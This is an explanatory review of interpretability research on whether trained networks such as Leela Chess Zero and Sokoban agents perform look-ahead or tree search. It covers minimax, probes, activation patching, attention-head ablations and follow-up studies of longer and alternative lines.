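# Shallow, partial and parallel look-ahead in trained networks, and how far "tree search" describes it

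## What a tree search does, and how researchers look for one inside a network

Tree search chooses an action by working out what could follow it. A program generates the situations that each available action would lead to, then repeats the step from those situations. It evaluates the situations it ends up with and uses those evaluations to choose its first action. The idea is about as old as computer chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) combined a formula for estimating how good a position is with the assumption that the opponent will find the strongest reply.

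A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose coefficients are adjusted by training, and nobody writes a tree search into it. In a game, its output is typically a probability for each possible move. Some trained networks nevertheless work out future moves while computing a single decision, and researchers have studied three cases closely. The network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero holds information about the move it will make next turn on the square where that move would land. Agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, lay out routes for the boxes from several ends at once. Small transformers trained to find paths through graphs and mazes process many stretches of path in parallel. Whether any of this should be called "search" depends on what a search has to contain.

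### A search small enough to do by hand

*CSEP 573 Notes 3* (2025), from a University of Washington course on artificial intelligence, gives an example with four outcomes. Pacman wants to eat a pellet to his right, and a ghost wants to stop him. Pacman moves left or right, then the ghost moves left or right. The example ends there, and each outcome has a score for Pacman.

| Pacman's first move | Scores after the ghost's two replies | Score after the worse reply |
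|---|---|---|
| Left | −8 or −5 | −8 |
| Right | −10 or +8 | −10 |

The ghost wants Pacman's score to be low, so Pacman can count on getting only the worse of the two scores on each row. Going left is therefore worth −8 and going right is worth −10. He goes left, away from the pellet. In one line:

$$\max(\min(-8,-5),\ \min(-10,+8)) = \max(-8,-10) = -8$$

This is the minimax algorithm. The present situation is the root of the tree, the situations one action later are its successors, and the four end points are leaves. The program starts with the values at the leaves and works up, taking the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where the program itself moves. The principal variation is the line that results when both sides play their best, which here is left, then the reply that makes Pacman lose 8.

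The best score in the tree, +8, does not affect the choice. A tree search need not visit every state it could reach, and a common refinement called alpha-beta pruning would skip the +8. Once the program has computed that left is worth −8 and has found the −10 under right, it can skip the remaining leaf, because right can be worth at most −10.

In real games such as chess, a program cannot search every line of play to the end. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 100 moves, counting each player's turn as one move (a ply, or half-move). Looking only three moves ahead gives 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 positions. Programs therefore stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is. According to the University of Washington notes, searching deeper before estimating tends to give better results.

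Other searches grow the tree in a different order or value its states differently. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, uses sampling. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program runs many simulated continuations, keeps the average result of each action it has tried, and plays the action with the best average when its time is up. The full Leela engine runs this kind of search around its network, but the studies of the network's internal look-ahead remove this search and examine the network alone.

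Breadth-first search suits problems without an opponent, such as finding a way through a maze. It keeps a frontier, the set of states it has reached but not yet expanded, and always expands the state closest to the start. Bidirectional search runs one search forward from the start and another backward from the goal until they meet. If every step has ten options and the goal is six steps away, a one-way search may have to reach about a million states, while two searches of three steps each reach about a thousand apiece. Both methods have little to pass back, since all that matters about a route is whether it reaches the goal and how long it is.

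### Seven properties to test for

The question of whether a network searches is too broad to test in an experiment. The Pacman example breaks down into seven properties, each of which a network could have or lack.

1. Separate future states. The situation after "left" and the situation after "right" are two distinct items in the program's memory. In a network, one would hope to find activations that encode a whole future position, and not only a move that will occur in it.
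2. A rule that generates them. Something must take a state and an action and produce the next state. Khandelwal and Gupta, in *CSE 473 Notes 1*, call this the successor function. The program tries its plans out on a model of the world and not in the world itself, and Hajishirzi, in *Agents & Search*, warns students that a search is only as good as that model.
3. Several alternatives. The program examines at least two first moves, including one that it goes on to reject.
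4. Evaluation of later states. Each leaf gets a number, either from the rules of the game or from an estimate.
5. Values passed back and compared. The −8 and the −10 both reach the root, and the larger one wins.
6. More computation buys more states. With extra time, the program looks deeper or wider.
7. An action that follows the result. Had the −10 been a −7, right would have been worth −7 and Pacman would have gone right. A search whose outcome left the action untouched would be idle.

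A handwritten program usually has all seven properties because its author put them there together. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, so a network with the third property may not have the fifth. For example, the version of Leela that researchers have studied was trained to imitate the results of Monte Carlo tree searches run by an earlier model. Such training pushes a network towards the conclusions of a search without specifying how to reach them.

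### Search, look-ahead and heuristics

Three ways of choosing a move are easy to confuse when one watches only the play.

A heuristic, as the term is used here, uses only the current position. One example is "move towards the pellet", which sends Pacman right, where a competent ghost makes him lose 10. Heuristics can be much better than that. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network might learn to favour purely because of its geometry on the board. Khandelwal and Gupta call an agent that uses only the current position a reflex agent, and one that decides based on hypothesized consequences a planning agent.

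Look-ahead means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one. A chess player who gives up a knight because her rook can then deliver checkmate is looking ahead, even if that is the only line she considered.

Tree search involves comparing several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares several. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Jenner explained that his team would have liked to find a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader. He also described two algorithms that their main experiments cannot distinguish. In one, the network starts from an attractive future checkmate and prepares for it. In the other, which, unlike the first, resembles minimax, the network evaluates various current moves by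 the best follow-up to each.

Work on Sokoban uses another term, *planning*. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to plan, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They wrote this definition for "model-free" agents, whose designers gave them no explicit model of the environment, so it allows any method of predicting consequences. It is looser than the seven properties. An agent could meet it by forming one route, detecting that a wall blocks it, and forming another, without representing a separate future board or scoring two routes against each other. Bush and colleagues also say that their agent's algorithm resembles "parallelized bidirectional search", which is a claim about how the computation is structured and needs its own evidence.

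Behaviour can't settle whether a network is searching. Each decision is a function of the network's input, so a sufficiently rich collection of heuristics could produce the same moves as a search. Bush and colleagues raise this worry about the Sokoban agent, which plays well and improves with extra computation, but learned heuristics might explain both. Researchers therefore study what happens between input and output.

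### Where a search could take place

The first of the two kinds of network discussed here is the transformer, the design behind current language models. It splits its input into tokens and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds something to these vectors. Part of what it adds comes from attention heads, which copy information from some tokens to others, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. In a language model the tokens are pieces of text. In Leela they are the 64 squares of the board, so researchers can examine what the network has stored "on h4" at a given layer and where that information goes next. Leela has 15 layers and runs each of them once per decision. It can't do more computation for a hard position, so the sixth property, more states for more computation, has no direct counterpart inside a single pass.

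The Sokoban agents are recurrent convolutional networks called Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs, or DRCs. Recurrent means that the network keeps a hidden state and updates it repeatedly with the same weights. Convolutional means that it updates each square of the grid from a small patch around that square, using the same rule everywhere. The agent that Bush and colleagues examined makes three of these updates, called ticks, before each action. Researchers can test for the sixth property by letting such an agent run for additional ticks and seeing whether it plays better.

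### Reading a network with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. For Sokoban, the fact might be whether the agent will later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Researchers let the agent play many levels to the end, label every square with what later happened there, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations at that square. Bush and colleagues use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the largest sum. They use simple probes because a powerful classifier might solve the puzzle itself, and researchers could then mistake its solution for the network's.

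Both teams guard against this with a baseline. Jenner and colleagues train the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, to show that the probe isn't computing the answer on its own. Bush and colleagues train their baseline probe on the raw board, to see how much of the answer a probe can get from the input alone. If the probe on the real network does far better than its baseline, the network has computed something that makes the answer easy to read.

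A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Probing for future moves also has a problem of its own. Even a pure reflex agent's future moves depend on the present position, so a probe might predict them from features that have nothing to do with planning. Jenner told Filan that he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about mechanism based on the probe result alone. A natural next step is to remove the direction that the probe found, but this was uninformative in Leela because random changes to the activations also often damaged its play.

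### Changing a network with patching and ablation

Interventions directly test whether a network uses a piece of information. In activation patching, researchers run the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added pawn. They then run the clean position again, but replace a single activation (say, everything stored on one square after one layer) with its value from the corrupted run, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information that differs between the two positions and that the network's output depended on.

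To measure the change, Jenner and colleagues use the log odds of the correct move, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to it. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Suppose that an intervention reduces the log odds by 1.5. The new value is −1.5, and converting back gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx \frac{1}{5.48} \approx 0.18$$

so the move has dropped from 50% to about 18%. A reduction of 1.5 always divides the odds by about 4.5, but what this does to the probability depends on the starting point. A move at 90% falls to about 67%, and one at 99% only to about 96%. An average log-odds reduction therefore doesn't translate into a single loss of probability, nor does it give the number of positions in which the network would now play something else.

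The choice of corruption matters because patching reveals nothing specific if the altered position is so different from the original that nearly every activation changes. Jenner and colleagues want a change that matters only for deep reasons, and they use a much weaker chess network to find one. They keep a corruption only if it pushes Leela's probability for the previously best move below 10% and doesn't lower the weaker network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2 (for example, from 50% to about 45%). The remaining corruptions affect Leela's output much more than the weaker network's. This makes look-ahead a likelier explanation for the effects that patching then finds, though Leela could also just have better heuristics.

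Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers set a component's contribution to zero and see what goes wrong. The component can be as large as a whole attention head or as small as one entry in its attention pattern, the number that controls how much information flows from one square to another. Zeroing almost anything can do some harm, so the result means little without a comparison, such as the same operation on a random square or on all the other entries of the same head.

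Patching and ablation show that a component matters, but researchers still have to interpret what it represents. In the interview, Jenner said that his probe is plainly about future moves but gives only correlational evidence, while his interventions give stronger evidence that is less obviously about look-ahead. The argument is strongest when both point to the same square. A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because a network may have another way to reach the same answer. Jenner guesses that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics suffice in easy positions, so removing the look-ahead there changes nothing.

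A more demanding test is to write a different plan into the network and check whether the network then takes the matching action. Bush and colleagues report that they can steer their Sokoban agent this way. Jenner said that his team had no such result for Leela.

To test whether a network compares alternatives, Filan suggested in the interview using a puzzle with two routes to checkmate, one by the knight and one by the rook. An experimenter would block the network's representation of the knight's mate and check whether the network switches to the rook. Jenner and colleagues deliberately excluded such positions from their main dataset. Each puzzle has a single winning move, and they kept only those with a fairly clear reply by the opponent, so that there would be one known future move to look for.

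## Two-move look-ahead on particular squares in Leela Chess Zero

The detailed study of look-ahead inside Leela starts with a 2024 paper by Jenner and colleagues. They claim only that, in certain difficult positions, the network's choice of move is affected by information about its own next move, which it holds on the square where the piece would land. The opponent replies in between, so this future move is the third in the line, two moves after the one the network is choosing.

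The paper uses one puzzle throughout. Black's king is in the corner, on h8, and White's queen covers the neighbouring square g8. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only response is to take the knight with a pawn. The capture opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. No other first move wins. The immediate effect of the knight move is to lose a piece for nothing, and the reason to play it is the rook move two moves later, on a different square.

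### The network

Leela's network has about 109 million parameters, roughly as many as the small version of the language model GPT-2. Its residual stream holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, 360 in total, and each head can copy information from any square to any other.

The input gives the piece on every square and general facts such as castling rights. It also contains a fixed list of 64 ones and zeros for each square, marking the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the basic geometry of chess moves from scratch.

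At its output, the network computes each move's score, or logit, from only two squares: the source square, where the piece stands, and the target square, where it would land.

$$\text{logit}(s \to t) = a_s \cdot b_t$$

One small sub-network turns the final vector on the source square $s$ into a vector $a_s$, and another turns the final vector on the target square $t$ into a vector $b_t$. The score of the move from $s$ to $t$ is the dot product of $a_s$ and $b_t$. A softmax converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities.

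In the knight puzzle, this design means that the score of the knight move depends on the final vectors of g6 and of the square the knight leaves. But whether the move is good depends on what a rook could do on h4. If the network uses that fact, information about h4 has to reach one of the other two squares by the end of the last layer. Since the network scores its current move from that move's source and target squares, Jenner and colleagues' working hypothesis was that it might also represent each future move on that move's own source and target squares.

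Training pushes the network's probability for each move towards the share of visits that move received in a tree search, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network. The trained network plays well even without search. A bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Jenner and colleagues place this rating clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

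Before studying the network, they made one change, fine-tuning it to behave the same with or without a history of earlier positions. The original takes in the last eight board positions, and inventing a consistent altered history for every patching experiment would have been very awkward. After the fine-tuning, they gave the network only the current board. The new version is as strong as the original, both on puzzles and in games against it. Their evidence that the internal mechanisms also stayed the same is, as they say, anecdotal.

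### Puzzles that a small network fails

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a principal variation of at least three moves. They wanted positions where simple pattern matching is unlikely to be enough, so they brought in a much smaller relative of Leela called Little Demon 2. It has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela. A puzzle had to pass three conditions:

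| Network | Move in the principal variation | Probability the network must give it |
|---|---|---|
| Little Demon 2 | Each of the solver's moves | 10% or less |
| Leela | Each of the solver's moves | 50% or more |
| Little Demon 2 | The opponent's first reply | 50% or more |

Each network computes these probabilities afresh from the position just before the move, so Leela has to find the knight move now and the rook move later, when that position arises. It makes sense to look for "rook to h4" inside the earlier computation because Leela would go on to play that move. The condition on the opponent's reply ensures that there is only one such move.

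About 22,500 puzzles pass, or 2.5% of the original collection. (Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601.) Puzzles whose 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square are overrepresented, making up 83% of those that pass compared with 47% of the original collection. Usually the solver sacrifices a piece on that square and the opponent takes it, as in the knight puzzle, and the small network is presumably bad at finding sacrifices.

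### Altered positions

Jenner and colleagues also used the small network to choose the altered positions for patching. They generated each candidate by adding one pawn on an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one non-pawn piece to an empty square. A typical position yields a few hundred candidates.

The researchers discarded changes with an obvious effect, such as an extra enemy pawn that attacks g6. They also discarded changes that make the position much better for the player, such as putting the opponent's queen where White can capture it, since the old best move then loses probability only because a better one has appeared. From the remaining changes, they picked the one that altered the small network's move probabilities the least.

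In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so a pawn there would block the rook's check. The knight can still jump to g6 and Black can still take it, but the sacrifice no longer leads to mate. The clean and altered positions therefore differ almost only in whether the sacrifice works, which is what look-ahead would have to determine.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

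The main patching experiment replaces the residual stream on one square after one layer, and repeats this for every square and layer. In the knight puzzle, the most sensitive square changes across layers. It is h6 in an early layer, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 dominates in the late layers.

Two of these follow from the design of the network. At the input, the two boards differ only on the altered square, so any difference has to start there. At the output, the knight move's score depends directly on g6. Nothing in the design makes h4 important in the layers between. No white piece stands there, and neither of the next two moves involves it.

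The same pattern holds on average across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues patched, one at a time, the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and kept only the largest effect in each puzzle. These maxima average 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

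This comparison favors the other squares because, in each position, the experiment counts only the one with the largest effect. That square may matter for an unrelated reason, such as an important defender standing there. The 3rd-move target is not selected this way, yet its effect is still more than three times as large. Anyone who attributes this result to generally important squares would have to explain why the important square is so often the one where the solver's next move lands.

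In the knight puzzle, the patch takes the vector on h4 from a run on an altered board, where the rook has no mate there, and puts it into the clean run. The other 63 squares are unchanged at that layer, yet the probability of the knight move drops. So by the middle layers, the vector on h4 contains information that bears on whether the sacrifice works. Patching alone doesn't show whether that information is "the rook will go here", "this square has a clear line to the king" or a mixture of both.

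The effects also vary considerably around these averages. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show practically no effect even after all the filtering. His team examined some of these puzzles by hand and could explain them away, though he added that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions, measuring the effect on the network's estimated probability of winning instead of on its move probabilities. The results were similar, apart from one additional attention head that seems important for the win estimate. Both outputs come from small, separate output stages on top of the same 15 layers, so the repeat checks that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of output but isn't independent evidence for look-ahead.

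### One entry in one attention head

The 3rd-move target square is important around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st-move target square dominates after layer 12, so something must carry information from one to the other. To find it, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

A head's attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. The entry of interest is the one that moves information from the 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target, which in the knight puzzle means from h4 to g6. In 29.8% of puzzles, this is the largest of the 4,096 entries in L12H12.

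The researchers then set only this entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Keeping this entry and zeroing the other 4,095 did much less damage. The effect of removing this one entry is probably the most striking result in the paper, since the whole network has about 1.5 million attention entries for a single position and this one was chosen in advance by a rule about future moves.

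Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of moves in the game. The network still computes forwards through its layers, and both squares are on the same input board. Look-ahead requires this kind of transfer because information about the rook's future move has to affect the score of the knight's present move.

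L12H12 cannot fully explain the look-ahead, however. By the same figures, the log odds fall by less than 1.5 in most puzzles, and some other entry of the head is larger in about 70%. Jenner and colleagues expect other heads to carry information in the same direction.

Patching L12H12 has a much smaller effect when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing the one entry, so the head may be doing a different job there. The researchers checked whether it was sending information to the square of the opponent's reply instead, but cutting that connection had an even smaller effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) breaks the head's effect down by type of position and finds that it matters most when the reply lands on the first move's square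 and the line ends in checkmate. The knight puzzle has both features, so it is the kind of position in which L12H12 matters most.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 can only pass on information already available on h4. For the rook move to count in favour of the knight sacrifice, the network has to relate h4 to the squares a rook there would affect, most importantly the king's square.

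Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could do this, which they call piece-movement heads. The attention pattern of each head closely resembles the legal moves of one type of piece. A knight head connects squares a knight's jump apart, and a rook head connects squares along ranks and files. The researchers inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. Together these make up more than a fifth of all heads in the network and are spread fairly evenly over its layers.

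They left out the other pieces for practical reasons. Few puzzles in the dataset start with a king move. Pawns move straight ahead but capture diagonally, and different heads seem to handle the two kinds of move. The network has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it can combine rook and bishop heads to cover a queen's moves.

Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that these heads help work out what the 3rd move would achieve. To test this, they zeroed the entries through which other squares take information from the move's target square, in the heads that match the moving piece. For example, when a rook moves to h4, they cut the flow of information out of h4 in all 29 rook heads. They left the connection to the piece's source square intact, d4 in this case, so that the network could still represent the move itself.

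The knight puzzle only illustrates this experiment. The researchers ran the actual test on puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, because a checkmate on that move would leave nothing further to work out.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. Two control experiments had little effect. One cut the flow out of the same square in the heads for other types of piece, and the other cut the flow out of a random square in the matching heads. So neither cutting the flow around an important square nor damaging the rook heads is enough on its own to ruin the output.

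The 60% figure isn't comparable with the 10% for L12H12. Cutting the flow out of one square in 29 rook heads removes more than 1,800 attention entries, while the L12H12 experiment removes only one.

It is also not entirely clear what the piece-movement heads compute. Jenner and colleagues say these heads probably serve many simpler purposes too. A network that worked out the position after the 3rd move would need the flow out of h4, but so would one that scored the rook move by counting the squares the rook would attack, and the ablation would damage both. None of the experiments looked for a representation of the whole board after the pawn takes the knight.

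### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

To find out what the network stores on the 3rd-move target, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the square $t_1$ where the first move lands, it predicts the square $t_3$ where the 3rd move will land:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the residual stream vector on a candidate square $y$, and $h_{t_1}$ is the vector on the first move's target square. The matrices $U$ and $V$ compress these vectors, respectively, from 768 numbers to 32. The dot product of the compressed vectors measures how well the squares match, and $c$ is a learned bias. The probe computes this score for all 64 candidate squares and turns the scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the first move's target square is g6, and the probe should give the highest probability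 to h4.

The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two vectors separately. An attention head computes part of its attention pattern the same way, so if the probe succeeds, a head could in principle find h4 from g6.

A second formula of the same kind, with its own matrices $U'$ and $V'$, then finds the source square $s_3$ of the 3rd move from its target:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U'^{\top} V'\, h_{t_3} + c'\right)$$

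This should lead from h4 back to d4, where the rook stands. Jenner and colleagues trained the two parts separately on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the remaining 30%.

The probe's accuracy for the 3rd-move target mostly rises through the layers and peaks at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe reaches only 15%. Guessing one of the 64 squares at random would be right less than 2% of the time, so even random weights preserve some usable information about the board. Most of the 92% must come from what the trained network has computed.

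The probe is given the first move's target square, and the selection leaves only puzzles with one clear future move to predict. The 92% figure therefore doesn't apply to ordinary positions, where the network's next move may depend on which of several reasonable replies the opponent picks.

In the selected puzzles, the probe adds evidence that patching alone does not provide. Apart from the squares that the design makes important, the square that matters most in the middle layers is also one from which the probe, a simple formula, can identify the future move. It is therefore hard to argue that the effects on h4 are unrelated to the rook moving there.

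### The missing reply, and the missing algorithm

A tree search would have to generate Black's capture on g6, because that move connects White's two moves. Yet Jenner and colleagues did not find that the 2nd move had a causal role comparable to the 3rd's. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, so patching can't separate their effects. In the rest, the 2nd move's target is one of the "other squares", where patching has only small effects.

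They offer two possible reasons. The opponent's reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs little computation to find it. The measurement may also miss the effect. If patching made the network lose track of Black's best reply, the knight move would look just as good as before, or better, so its log odds would not fall. Even a network that performed a full minimax calculation might therefore show no effect, which makes this a weak null result. Cruz also found no significant direct role for a distinct second move in any type of puzzle, although probes could read some information about it.

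Jenner and colleagues also don't know why target squares matter so much more than source squares. Information about the rook's move could just as well have been concentrated on d4, the square the rook leaves.

The experiments identify a place where information about the 3rd move accumulates, some heads that may help work out what that move does, and one head that often carries the result to the 1st move. The larger gap is that they don't explain how the network singles out the rook move from all the moves it might make next. Part of the difficulty is an unusual component of Leela called smolgen, which adjusts every attention pattern using information from the whole board. This makes it hard to trace why a head connects one pair of squares and not another, and Jenner and colleagues analysed the finished attention patterns without explaining how they arise.

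The main experiments don't address whether the network compares lines of play, but Jenner told Filan about an informal test of this. His team set up positions in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. The network's evaluation stayed high when they intervened on only one of the moves, but fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects when they intervened on both. One would expect this if the network took something like the maximum over the two options. The team tried only a few puzzles, though, and never ran a systematic experiment. Cruz has since studied alternative lines more thoroughly, along with moves beyond the third.

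In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply to the paper, the pseudonymous writer p.b. raises a different objection, about what should count as looking ahead. Leela may simply have learned patterns that span several moves. One such pattern might be that a knight move to g6 is strong when the king is in the corner, the queen covers g8 and a rook can get to an open h-file. A network that recognised this pattern would also need information about h4, so damaging that information would also hurt its play. The two explanations would differ only in unfamiliar cases, for instance if a black piece could block the check in a way that never came up in training. A general procedure for trying out moves would detect the block, but a stored pattern might not.

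The patching results can't rule this out, but the attention results count against an extreme version of it, in which the network stores a separate pattern for each arrangement of pieces. The relevant entry in L12H12 connects whichever two squares the solver's moves land on, and the piece-movement heads do similar work all over the board, so many different positions share some of the machinery. How much of the rest is stored patterns is an open question. The objection weakens the claim that Leela runs a general search procedure more than it weakens the claim that Leela represents its next move and uses it, which is all "look-ahead" means here.

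### How the choice of puzzles limits the claim

Each of the filters makes look-ahead easier to detect, and each also narrows the range of positions to which the result applies.

The researchers used only puzzles that Leela solves, so that they would know which future move to look for. When Leela chooses a wrong move, it could be following any of many wrong lines. But this selection also excludes every case in which look-ahead fails or something else outweighs it. Sandmann and colleagues have since replicated the main experiments on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

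Little Demon 2's failure shows only that the heuristics of a 390,000-parameter network are not good enough, so the difficulty of the puzzles is only modest evidence of look-ahead. Where the interventions have their effects is stronger evidence.

The puzzles were probably not selected to favor the results. Jenner and colleagues chose their cutoffs by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and they report that they didn't adjust the cutoffs in response to any of the results. The filters also use only the two networks' move probabilities, not their activations, so they can't have selected puzzles for a strong signal on the 3rd-move target.

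How often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play is unknown. The experiments use a small, particularly tactical fraction of chess puzzles, which are themselves unusual positions, picked from games because one move is much better than the rest. The researchers explicitly don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof" in the first version of the paper, from June 2024, but changed this to "clear evidence" in the conference version. The earlier phrase is more fitting because results from hand-picked conditions can show that training can produce look-ahead in a network like this, but not how much of Leela's strength depends on it.

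The selection also affects the size of the reported effects. When Jenner and colleagues split the dataset, nearly every effect they had measured was stronger in puzzles where the reply lands on the first move's square. Those puzzles have a weight of 83% in the overall averages but make up 47% of the original Lichess collection. A sample with the original proportions would probably have produced smaller effects, even if every puzzle in it were equally hard.

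## Longer lines and alternative lines in Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for a single future move on the line that Leela goes on to play. In a follow-up published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Cruz asked how much further ahead the same network looks and whether it also represents a second line. He found traces of the player's own moves up to the 7th and signs of look-ahead on two lines at once. But how the network handles a future move depends heavily on which moves share a square, a detail that makes no difference to a tree search.

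### Sorting puzzles by their squares

Cruz labels each puzzle by the target squares of its moves. The first target square is numbered 1, and a later move gets a new number only if no earlier move in the line landed on its target square. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures it there (1 again) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the label is 112.

| Label | What happens |
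|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player continues on another square |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares |
| 122 | The player captures the piece with which the opponent has just replied |
| 111 | All three moves land on the same square, so the last two are captures |

Longer lines get longer labels, such as 11223. The labels don't record which pieces move or where on the board they are. They also leave out the squares the pieces move from, because splitting the puzzles labelled 112 by those squares made no significant difference to the patching results. The prefix M marks lines that contain checkmate, and N marks lines that don't.

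Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the original study for lines of three and five moves. For seven-move lines, he selected about 2,200 new puzzles from the four million on Lichess. He also found 609 positions with two good lines.

The seven-move puzzles were selected with looser criteria. The small network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's first reply didn't have to be obvious. Leela had to give each of the first three moves a probability of at least 50%, but later moves had no minimum. In some of these puzzles, Leela might therefore miss the 7th move even when given the position where it should be played, and then one wouldn't expect to find that move in its earlier computation.

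### How far ahead the signal reaches

The 7th move is the player's fourth, counting the one the network is choosing now. To test whether Leela has any information about it, Cruz trained probes on 1123456 puzzles, where nearly every move has its own square. The probes get less accurate with each further move, and at the 7th-move square they do only slightly better than the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

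Patching gives similar results. Replacing the activations on the 5th move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most five-move sets, and in some of them strongly. Patching the 7th move's target square has a small but nonzero effect in most seven-move sets. The evidence for look-ahead to the 5th move is fairly solid, but for the 7th it consists of a probe that performs close to its baseline and a small patching effect, in puzzles that Leela may not fully solve.

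By contrast, the opponent's 4th move, when distinct, never has a significant direct effect under patching, and neither does the 2nd. Yet in 12345 puzzles a probe can read the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy. The probe reads the opponent's 4th move less accurately than the player's 5th. This would be odd if the network worked the line out one move at a time, since the 5th move answers the 4th. The result isn't conclusive, because the network may store the opponent's moves in a form that suits the probe less well, or the same 5th move may work against several replies.

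In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example from a larger Leela network, BT4, in which the opponent's reply does leave a trace. They trained simplified substitutes for the network's layers. Each substitute approximates a layer's output using a small number of active "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". The researchers then suppressed features one at a time to find those that most affect a given move.

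One of Lin and colleagues' examples is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. Features for the rook's attack are active on h4, and another feature carries this information to g6, much as Jenner and colleagues described. The network also encodes that the pawn on h7 defends g6, which makes the capture possible, but encoding this is much less than representing the board after the capture. This is a single example, and Lin and colleagues did not measure how common such cases are.

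### The same patterns at different depths

The effect of patching the 5th move's target varies greatly from one set of puzzles to another. These three sets all begin with 112 and differ only in what happens afterwards:

| Set | What happens on moves 3, 4 and 5 | Pattern | Effect of patching the 5th move's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | AAC | Strong |
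| 11234 | Three different squares | ABC | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | ACC | Weak |

The letters stand for the squares of a player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Cruz finds the same order for the 3rd move, where the effect is largest in the 112 set, smaller in the 123 set and smallest in the 122 set. At the 7th move, ACC again has the smallest effect, but AAC and ABC are about equal. The order is only a tendency, since it also does not hold for the 3rd move in some five-move sets.

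The weak effect for ACC could also arise because a single square holds whatever the network stores about both the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. Losing information about the follow-up should make the first move look worse, but losing information about a strong reply should make it look better. If patching removes both, the two effects may partly cancel, and the measurement could understate how much the network uses the square.

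The importance of particular attention heads also depends on the pattern. In the three-move puzzles, the largest effect of patching any head is 0.73, for L12H12 in the 112 set, which is enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. L12H12 matters much less in 122 and 123 puzzles, where patching any single head has no strong effect.

In longer lines, L12H12 also carries information from later moves. In 11223 puzzles, it connects the 5th move's target to the targets of the 3rd and 1st moves. In a few seven-move sets, it has a small role in carrying information from the 7th move's target directly to the 1st's. When a line contains the same pattern twice, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

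Three other groups of puzzles depend more on different heads:

- L12H17 does little in three-move puzzles but matters in several five-move sets, where it carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's. It is more active when the line doesn't end in checkmate, the reverse of L12H12. In 11231 puzzles, the network relies on it more than on L12H12.
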